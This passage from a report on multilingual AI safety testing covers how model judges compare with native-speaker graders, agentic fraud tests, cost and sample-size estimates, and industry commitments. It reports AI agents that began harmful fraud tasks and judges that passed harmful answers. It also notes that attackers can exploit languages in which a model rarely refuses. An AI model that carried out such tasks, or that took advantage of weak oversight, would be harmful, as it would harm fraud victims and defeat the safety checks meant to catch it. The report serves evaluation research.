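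Grading by native speakers has problems too. Canada's institute had one native speaker grade the Telugu answers. That person marked many answers as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, so a model that didn't understand the question could be scored as safe even by a competent grader. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Yoruba and Pidgin graders agreed much more often, differing on harm in 2.5% and 4.7% of answers, perhaps because they had settled on written guidelines and examples before they started.

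### Why high agreement can hide missed harm

When most answers are safe, a judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss most of the harmful answers. Japan's institute published the full counts for one set of 400 prompts that it gave to both models. People found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. People found 30 of the second model's answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 19 of them, yet it agreed with people on 95% of that model's answers.

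The judge never rejected an answer in this set that people had accepted. A developer could have trusted its rejections, but not its approvals.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each call 90% of answers safe. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 95% of the time, κ is (0.95 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the second model in Japanese, κ is only about 0.52.

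### The later test of agents

The same governments then tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. The judges had to read everything the agent did, including its reasoning and each use of a tool.

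Both judges did much worse than the one in the earlier test. The larger judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller on 23–41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The smaller judge's developer says the model supports only English, so some of its disagreement with people was predictable.

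In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the human graders. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the human graders usually failed it for what it had already done, but a judge might pass it because it had not finished. The judges also misunderstood some tasks. For example, they treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter.

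Judging an agent is probably harder than judging a chat answer, but that may not explain the whole increase in disagreement. The models and tasks were also different, and this time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet, so people were less likely to copy them. Some of the disagreement had little to do with safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. UK AISI concludes that judges can give a rough indication but cannot yet reliably replace people in tests of agents.

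Few low-resource languages have a public institute that could grade answers like these. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) finds that the countries in joint tests are mostly rich and that the lead institutes run the models. Kenya's institute graded the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In a later test of agents, it wrote new fraud tasks but did not run any models. Neither test covered Yoruba, Hausa or Bengali.

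### Two checks that point in opposite directions

The Stanford study has the best evidence for model judges. Two people graded 300 answers from three models, 30 in each language, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of them. Their κ values were 0.80 and 0.83, much higher than the Japanese result. If a judge is that accurate everywhere, native graders would add little for prompts of this kind.

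Native speakers helped grade the answers only in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. For the other six non-English languages, the graders relied on Google Translate. Agreement was perfect in three of those six, Swahili, Arabic and Korean. In Chinese, Thai and Bengali, average κ was between 0.73 and 0.80, lower than in every translated language except Javanese. Perhaps native speakers noticed things that the translations hid. But with 30 answers per language, one or two verdicts can change κ a lot, so the pattern may be chance.

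The choice of judge also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 regrade some of the answers, GPT-4o mini's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. A difference of that size could easily create or hide a gap between two languages. As judges, GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini agreed with one another least in Javanese, followed by Bengali.

Aakanksha and colleagues got much less encouraging results when they checked the grading in their Aya experiment. They paid native speakers of all six languages to grade a sample of the answers that GPT-4 had graded.

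| Version of the model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| SFT only | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO only | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| DPO after SFT | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

This agreement is weaker than Aakanksha and colleagues suggest when they call it high and treat it as support for using GPT-4. The figures for the untrained model imply that GPT-4 missed roughly half of the answers that people considered harmful. After SFT, a developer relying on GPT-4 would think that about one answer in nine was harmful, while native speakers would say one in four.

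GPT-4 was much better at comparing the four versions. It ranked them in the same order as people did, and its grades showed that SFT had reduced harmful answers by 64%, compared with 55% in the human grades. A judge that misses half of the harmful answers can still detect an improvement if it misses about the same share for each version.

The Stanford judge may have done so much better for several reasons. GPT-5.2 is far newer than the GPT-4 of 2024. The Stanford prompts came from English, while the Aya sample included local harms, which a judge may not recognise. And in the Aya check, native speakers graded every language. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The Stanford study tested neither local harms nor Hausa, so it would be risky to assume, for example, that a newer judge can reliably grade answers about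 local harms in Hausa.

### What a cheap test cannot tell apart

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* shows that a multilingual safety test can be run without native speakers. Its author, Madhava Gaikwad, took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, translated them into five languages with an open translation model, gave them to Llama-3.1-8B, and used a small guard model to label the answers. The whole test took about two hours on one computer.

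Gaikwad dropped 25 copyright requests because they measured ability instead of safety. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so it looked safer in Yoruba. Treating Qwen's low harm rate as evidence of safety is the same error. The problem was obvious in the copyright requests even without a Yoruba speaker, but it would have been much harder to spot in the other requests.

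For the remaining 75 requests, the guard model flagged none of the English answers but 9.3% of the answers in other languages (35 of 375). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0013), but it has at least four possible causes. The translations may have changed the requests, the guard model may have misclassified the answers, Llama may have been trained on too little text in these languages to handle them well, or the requests may have meant something different in another culture.

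Gaikwad checked the translations by keeping only requests on which two translation systems largely agreed, and the rates moved by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did not run a similar check on the guard model. If it wrongly labelled 9% of safe answers in these languages as unsafe, that would explain the entire result. The highest rate for Yoruba, 24% on one group of 25 requests, comes from six answers that no Yoruba speaker had read.

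Gaikwad argues that the rates should be treated as a lower bound, since fully localised prompts might expose more failures. They may, but the guard model's mistakes could just as easily have made the rates too high. The test is still a good way to choose answers for review, because it narrowed 375 answers to 35 suspicious ones, few enough for speakers of the five languages to read in full. They would also need to read some of the approved answers, because the Japanese results suggest that harm is most likely to go unnoticed in answers a judge has approved.

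### Where a model judge is enough

A model judge is probably good enough to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts if it reads the language well and the harms are familiar. Zhang and colleagues' results also support using one for simple cases, where a model either refuses outright or plainly helps with a crime. Several judges together can pick out doubtful answers for a person to read, though they will miss any error they all make.

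The evidence does not support using a judge alone to measure how safe a model is in a low-resource language. That requires an accurate rate of harmful answers, and judges have missed half or more of them even in languages with plenty of text. Judges are also a poor choice for grading agents, for assessing local harms, and for any language in which the tested model often fails to understand the question.

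Native speakers could correct the judge's rate by grading only a random sample of the answers it approved. In the Japanese test, the judge rejected about 10% of the first model's answers and approved the rest. Someone who read 100 of the approved answers, chosen at random, would have found about 11 unacceptable ones. Adding 11% of the approved answers (about 10% of all answers) to the 10% the judge rejected gives an estimate of about 20%, the same rate people found by grading all 400. For a language like Yoruba, the readers would also need to mark answers that showed no understanding, because otherwise those answers would still be counted as safe.

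A native speaker who reads a sample of 100 approved answers can find common failures. But if only one approved answer in 500 contained dangerous local advice, the sample would probably not include any.

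## What native-speaker work costs and how many languages it can reach

A rough estimate suggests that a basic safety test written by native speakers in one language is fairly cheap, though few projects publish their budgets. Supporters of cheaper methods often say that native speakers cost too much, but it is harder to find the right people and to keep the test useful once they have written it.

### An estimate for one language

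Suppose a developer wants 900 prompts written by native speakers, about as many as Aya has per language, and two native speakers to grade six models' answers to all of them.

| Task | Calculation | Hours | Cost at $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 900 prompts × 10 minutes | 150 | $2,250 |
| Grading | 900 prompts × 6 models × 2 people × 1 minute | 180 | $2,700 |
| Total | | 330 | $4,950 |

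At that price, 100 languages would cost $495,000. All of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would cost about $35 million, though models can barely write most of them, so there would be little to test. For comparison, Google announced two $30 million funds at a single event, one for AI in government and one for AI in science (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

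The times and wage are guesses. At $5 an hour, a language would cost $1,650, and at $50, which a doctor or lawyer might charge, it would cost $16,500. Ten minutes may be too little for a prompt about a disputed local subject, and one minute is too little for a long answer. The estimate also excludes recruitment, training, counselling, management and running the models. If those costs doubled the total, 100 languages would cost about $1 million.

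For their image-model study, Rastogi and colleagues budgeted $120–150 per student, or $63,000–79,000 for 524 students. That comes to $2.40–3.00 for each of the 26,139 failures the students submitted, close to the $2.50 that the estimate above allows for writing a prompt. This is only a rough check, and the close match is partly luck, because the students were judging images and may not have spent ten minutes on each. Hourly rates are harder to find. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, the study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, says that its graders received fair pay but doesn't give the amount.

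### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful prompts unsafely in English and 10% in Hausa. A small test could easily miss that difference. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. The number of prompts they need in each language is then:

n = [ 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

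Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and p̄ is their average. The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance. For rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435, so 900 prompts are plenty for one overall comparison.

A set of 435 prompts is too small to compare the languages separately for each type of harm. With Aya's nine types, the developer would need 9 × 435 = 3,915 prompts, which would raise the cost to about $21,500 per language. Even if the model were equally safe in both languages, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one of the nine comparisons would falsely show a difference.

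Safer models need to be tested on more prompts. It takes about 1,140 prompts per language to tell a 2% failure rate from a 4% one, and the Claude and DeepSeek models in the Stanford study failed at roughly those rates.

A developer can save some of this work by using the same prompts in both languages, since a prompt that is hard in one is often hard in the other. Suppose the model fails on 7 of every 200 prompts in both languages, 3 only in English and 13 only in Hausa. The failure rates are still 5% and 10%, but about 250 prompts are enough. If native speakers write the prompts, someone has to translate them into English first, as the Aya writers did.

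The African benchmark has only about 140 tests in Amharic, so, like the rest of the benchmark, they are better for finding faults than for measuring how common they are. If a developer compared the results with those from 140 English prompts, there would be about a 35% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%. For an 80% chance, the rates would have to be about 5% and 15%. By GSMA's count, 14.5% of all the benchmark's tests concern harmful instructions and 6.1% concern hate or harassment. If the Amharic tests have the same mix, about 20 of them cover harmful instructions and eight or nine cover hate or harassment, so one changed verdict would move the failure rate for hate or harassment by more than 11 percentage points.

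### How much native data training needs

Training may need fewer native examples than testing does. Early evidence came from hate speech detection. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on between 10 and 2,000 labelled posts in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hindi and Arabic, after first training some of them on 20,000 English posts. They repeated the training with ten random samples of each size, because results from a handful of posts depend heavily on which posts are chosen.

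The table shows average macro F1 scores for three sizes. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful posts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model and test | 20 posts | 200 posts | 2,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian only, tested on similar Italian posts | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| English first, tested on similar Italian posts | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| English first, tested on similar Arabic posts | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
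| English first, tested on a separate Arabic test suite | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The Italian-only model gained 0.33 from the first 180 extra posts and only 0.06 from the next 1,800. English training made up for much of the missing Italian data when there were few Italian posts, but made little difference from 200 posts onwards.

Röttger and colleagues found that each doubling of the data produced about the same gain, roughly 5.5 points out of 100 for the Spanish-only model. If every example cost $2.50, going from 100 to 200 examples would cost $250, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 would cost $2,500 for the same gain.

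The last row of the table shows that as the Arabic data grew, the model did better on posts like those it had trained on but worse on a suite of test cases it had never seen. By 2,000 posts, it was labelling almost all of those cases as harmless. The same happened in Hindi. Part of the reason may be that the Hindi and Arabic collections had the lowest shares of hateful posts, 12.3% and 22.5%. Röttger and colleagues recommend labelling a small set first, then collecting more from varied sources.

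Those were small classifiers, and none of the five languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl thresholds. But later work on chat models also produced large gains from little data. Aziz and colleagues needed only 64 examples in the target language, and Zhao and colleagues used 100 translated examples.

Supervised fine-tuning is expensive because it needs safe answers in every language, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Other methods avoid this need. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) take layers from a model trained for safety in English and swap or blend them into a model trained for a low-resource language, with no further training. The combined model gave less harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well on general tests as the original model for the low-resource language. But building that original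 model still takes instruction data in the language.

None of these results shows how many examples a model needs to learn about local harms that are new to it. Examples of one such harm may not help with another, so native speakers who write training data should try to cover many harms, even with only a few prompts for each. They could spend most of their remaining time on testing, which needs hundreds of prompts that the model hasn't trained on.

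### Whether money or people runs out first

The 155 professionals in the *Amplify Initiative* wrote about 52 queries each. At that rate, writing 900 prompts in one language would take about 17 people, which sounds easy to arrange for a language with millions of speakers. Covering 100 languages would take about 1,700 people, plus graders.

In the Yoruba and Pidgin study, researchers found so few qualified annotators that they corrected machine translations of the prompts instead of translating them from scratch, even though Yoruba has around 42 million speakers. The shortage also limited them to two graders per language. At one minute per answer, those two could have graded all 2,400 answers in a language, not just the sample behind the published rates, for about $1,200. Wages were therefore probably not the main obstacle, although the researchers say a tight budget limited which models they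 could test.

This kind of shortage may have more to do with how the work is organised than with the number of capable speakers. The MSafeTemp researchers asked for unpaid volunteers and got 15 completed forms for 60 languages. Rastogi and colleagues found hundreds of students by working through universities. According to Zindi, 1,213 people joined the African challenge, although only 295 were active.

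Developers can also ask less of the people they recruit by not requiring AI expertise. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created in India with community health workers. The workers contributed what they knew about how people ask about their health and how long an answer they want.

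A language with a few thousand speakers may not have seventeen people who write it comfortably and are willing to spend days on harmful material, however much the work pays.

People who can test whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks are even scarcer. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this testing requires both native fluency and deep knowledge of the field for each language. Testers have to judge whether an answer gives someone more help than they could have got elsewhere, as well as whether the model answered at all. A developer could pair a Hausa speaker with a biologist, for example, but export-control laws may restrict who is allowed to see the material.

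### Dialects and mixed languages

The estimate covers only one version of each language, but many languages have several dialects and more than one script. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to report results for these separately where it matters. A language with three main dialects and two scripts would have six versions, and a full test of each would cost about $30,000. Writers could reuse many prompts, but speakers of each dialect would still have to adapt them.

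Many Yoruba speakers also switch between Yoruba, Pidgin and English, and a model can behave differently in each. Qwen3-32B understood most of the Pidgin prompts but few of the Yoruba ones, so its Yoruba results barely help predict how it would respond to the same person writing in Pidgin. The study tested each language separately, so it doesn't show how models respond to messages that combine them.

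Developers could not afford to test every mixture, but they could ask writers to type as they would to a friend, and then not standardize what they write. The test would then at least include the mixtures people commonly use.

### Harm to the people who do the work

Under the estimate, each grader would work 90 hours and read 5,400 answers to harmful prompts. Röttger and colleagues warn that labelling hateful material can harm the people who do it, which is partly why they wanted to reduce the amount of labelling. In the Yoruba study, the researchers told graders in advance what they would be reading, which lets people decline but doesn't make the material less upsetting for those who accept. Many of the Punjab students in the image-model project went to its counsellor.

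Developers could shorten shifts, spread the work over more people and let workers skip certain subjects. All of this is harder when there are few qualified speakers. If only two people can grade Yoruba answers, for example, neither can easily take a month off.

A larger budget also doesn't guarantee fair pay, because pay depends on how the organisers distribute the money. If each published test in the African challenge had taken ten minutes to write, the prize money would have come to about $7 an hour, or less counting the time spent on rejected submissions. Most participants won nothing. A contest is a cheap way to find failures, but any cost comparison with a paid project should account for the fact that most of the labour was unpaid.

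### Leaks and ageing tests

A test stops working once a model has trained on it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such leaks into training data are harder to detect in languages other than English, and that translated tests may be compromised from the start. A model trained on the English original may recognise the Hausa version too. Prompts written by native speakers avoid that problem at first, but they can also leak later.

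Developers therefore need to keep some prompts private and replace them regularly. Suppose a project replaced a third of its 900 prompts each year and graded six new models. Writing the new prompts would cost $750 and grading would cost $2,700, for a yearly total of $3,450 per language, or $345,000 for 100 languages. Most of the cost of a test recurs every year, which may suit a company's budget but is awkward for a university project with a single grant.

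Keeping test prompts secret also makes them harder for small teams to use. The African benchmark, released on 29 July 2026 according to tech.africa, is public, so a small team in Kano or Addis Ababa can use it without asking anyone. However, a developer can also train on it and report a perfect score, and public prompts may help people misuse models. A sensible compromise is to publish some of the prompts on familiar harms and withhold the rest, along with any about weapons.

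Private prompts can leak, and each new language involves more translators, translation services and annotation platforms. The Forum notes that many of them have no vetting for dangerous technical material. This hardly matters for most prompts about insults or fraud, but for a detailed question about a pathogen, it could matter more than the test result.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Forum accepts that nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth. Its brief of July 2026 suggests three tiers:

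- **Full capability:** a set of priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources.
- **Basic capability:** additional languages.
- **Minimum safety floor:** low-resource languages, along with some targeted research.

Putting the most work into the most widely used languages makes sense for ordinary users, but someone seeking help with a weapon can choose a language where the model is less safe. Suppose a model answers 2% of harmful requests in the languages that make up 99% of its conversations, and 30% in a language that makes up the other 1%. The average across all conversations is 2.3%, but a person who switches to the less safe language faces a model that answers 30% of harmful requests.

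The Forum recognises this problem and says adversarial testing should cover more languages than the tiers suggest, because attackers can exploit any language, including one with few users. This is a large exception, since the brief is about weapons and cyberattacks, where attackers matter most. The tiers fit local harms better. A false belief about medicine in one part of Ghana mainly endangers people there, so the number of speakers is a reasonable guide to how much testing to do.

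A floor would protect against attackers only if it set a maximum failure rate, and the Forum doesn't propose one. Suppose the maximum were 5%. If a model answered 59 randomly chosen prompts safely, a developer could be 95% confident that its failure rate on such prompts was below 5%. Writing 59 prompts would take about ten hours and cost $150. However, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would answer all 59 safely only 30% of the time, so a practical test would have to be larger and allow a few failures.

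The risk is greatest in languages that a model understands well but in which it rarely refuses harmful requests. These aren't necessarily the languages with the least text, because a model that barely understands a language can't give much useful help in it. GPT-4o mini, for example, understood most of the prompts in Yoruba and refused almost none. Developers could look for this pattern with cheap automated tests in many languages, then pay native speakers to check the ones that look worst. Transfer methods and generated data could fix much of the problem, because a request for help making a bomb is as recognisable in Yoruba as in English.

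### What companies have promised

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several Indian companies signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", as The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports, and to work with local groups on evaluations for under-represented languages. The companies can choose the tools, the benchmarks and which of their AI systems to test.

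Mint's *AI Summit* (2026) quotes the document as saying that companies "aspire to improve AI performance and high-quality experiences for users across the globe". That aim concerns quality, and a company could act on it without measuring refusals. Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes the languages to be tested as under-represented, but in the wording given by The Indian Express and Mint, that term applies only to the work with local groups. A company could apparently keep its promise to evaluate a subset by testing how well a model answers general questions in Hindi and French.

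The only deadline is for statistics on how people use AI, which companies promised to publish by the next summit, in Switzerland. The press accounts mention no date for the language evaluations, no minimum number of languages and no requirement to publish the results.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, complained that the outcome left out many of the risks people had discussed at the summit. Bhatia and colleagues call the language commitment clear but non-binding, and warn that it could become a box-ticking exercise without more money and research. It seems less clear than they suggest, because it leaves companies to choose both the languages and the test. Bhatia and colleagues also want independent evaluators and regular publication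 of detailed results, which would do more to hold companies to the commitment.

### Why the market may not pay

Schlaepfer (2026) argues in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that market forces have not brought enough investment to low-resource languages and probably won't. Competition pushes companies to improve a few leading models in a few dominant languages. Speakers of other languages get less from AI, and the disadvantage builds up over time. They may also pay more for the same service, because models split text in many of these languages into more pieces and companies usually charge by the piece.

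The cost estimate partly supports this argument. A $4,950 test costs about a dollar per speaker for a language with 5,000 speakers, which a company might never earn back. For Bengali, which has 230 million speakers, it costs a tiny fraction of a cent per speaker, too little to explain why a company would go without one. A more likely explanation is that few customers ask for a test and nobody penalises a company that has none. Test sets are also easy to share, so each company can wait for another to pay.

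Schlaepfer wants governments to agree on which languages to fund first and to share the work across borders, since calling for investment in thousands of languages at once would be impractical. Governments could also require companies to invest in local languages as a condition of public contracts. Archives and public broadcasters could refuse access to their recordings and texts unless a developer promised to make its models safer and more useful in the local language.

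These tools would probably work best for languages such as Swahili or Bengali, which have government support and large markets. A small minority language may have neither, and its speakers may not trust the government to decide what counts as harmful in it. A grant to a local university or community group might help them more than a condition in a contract.
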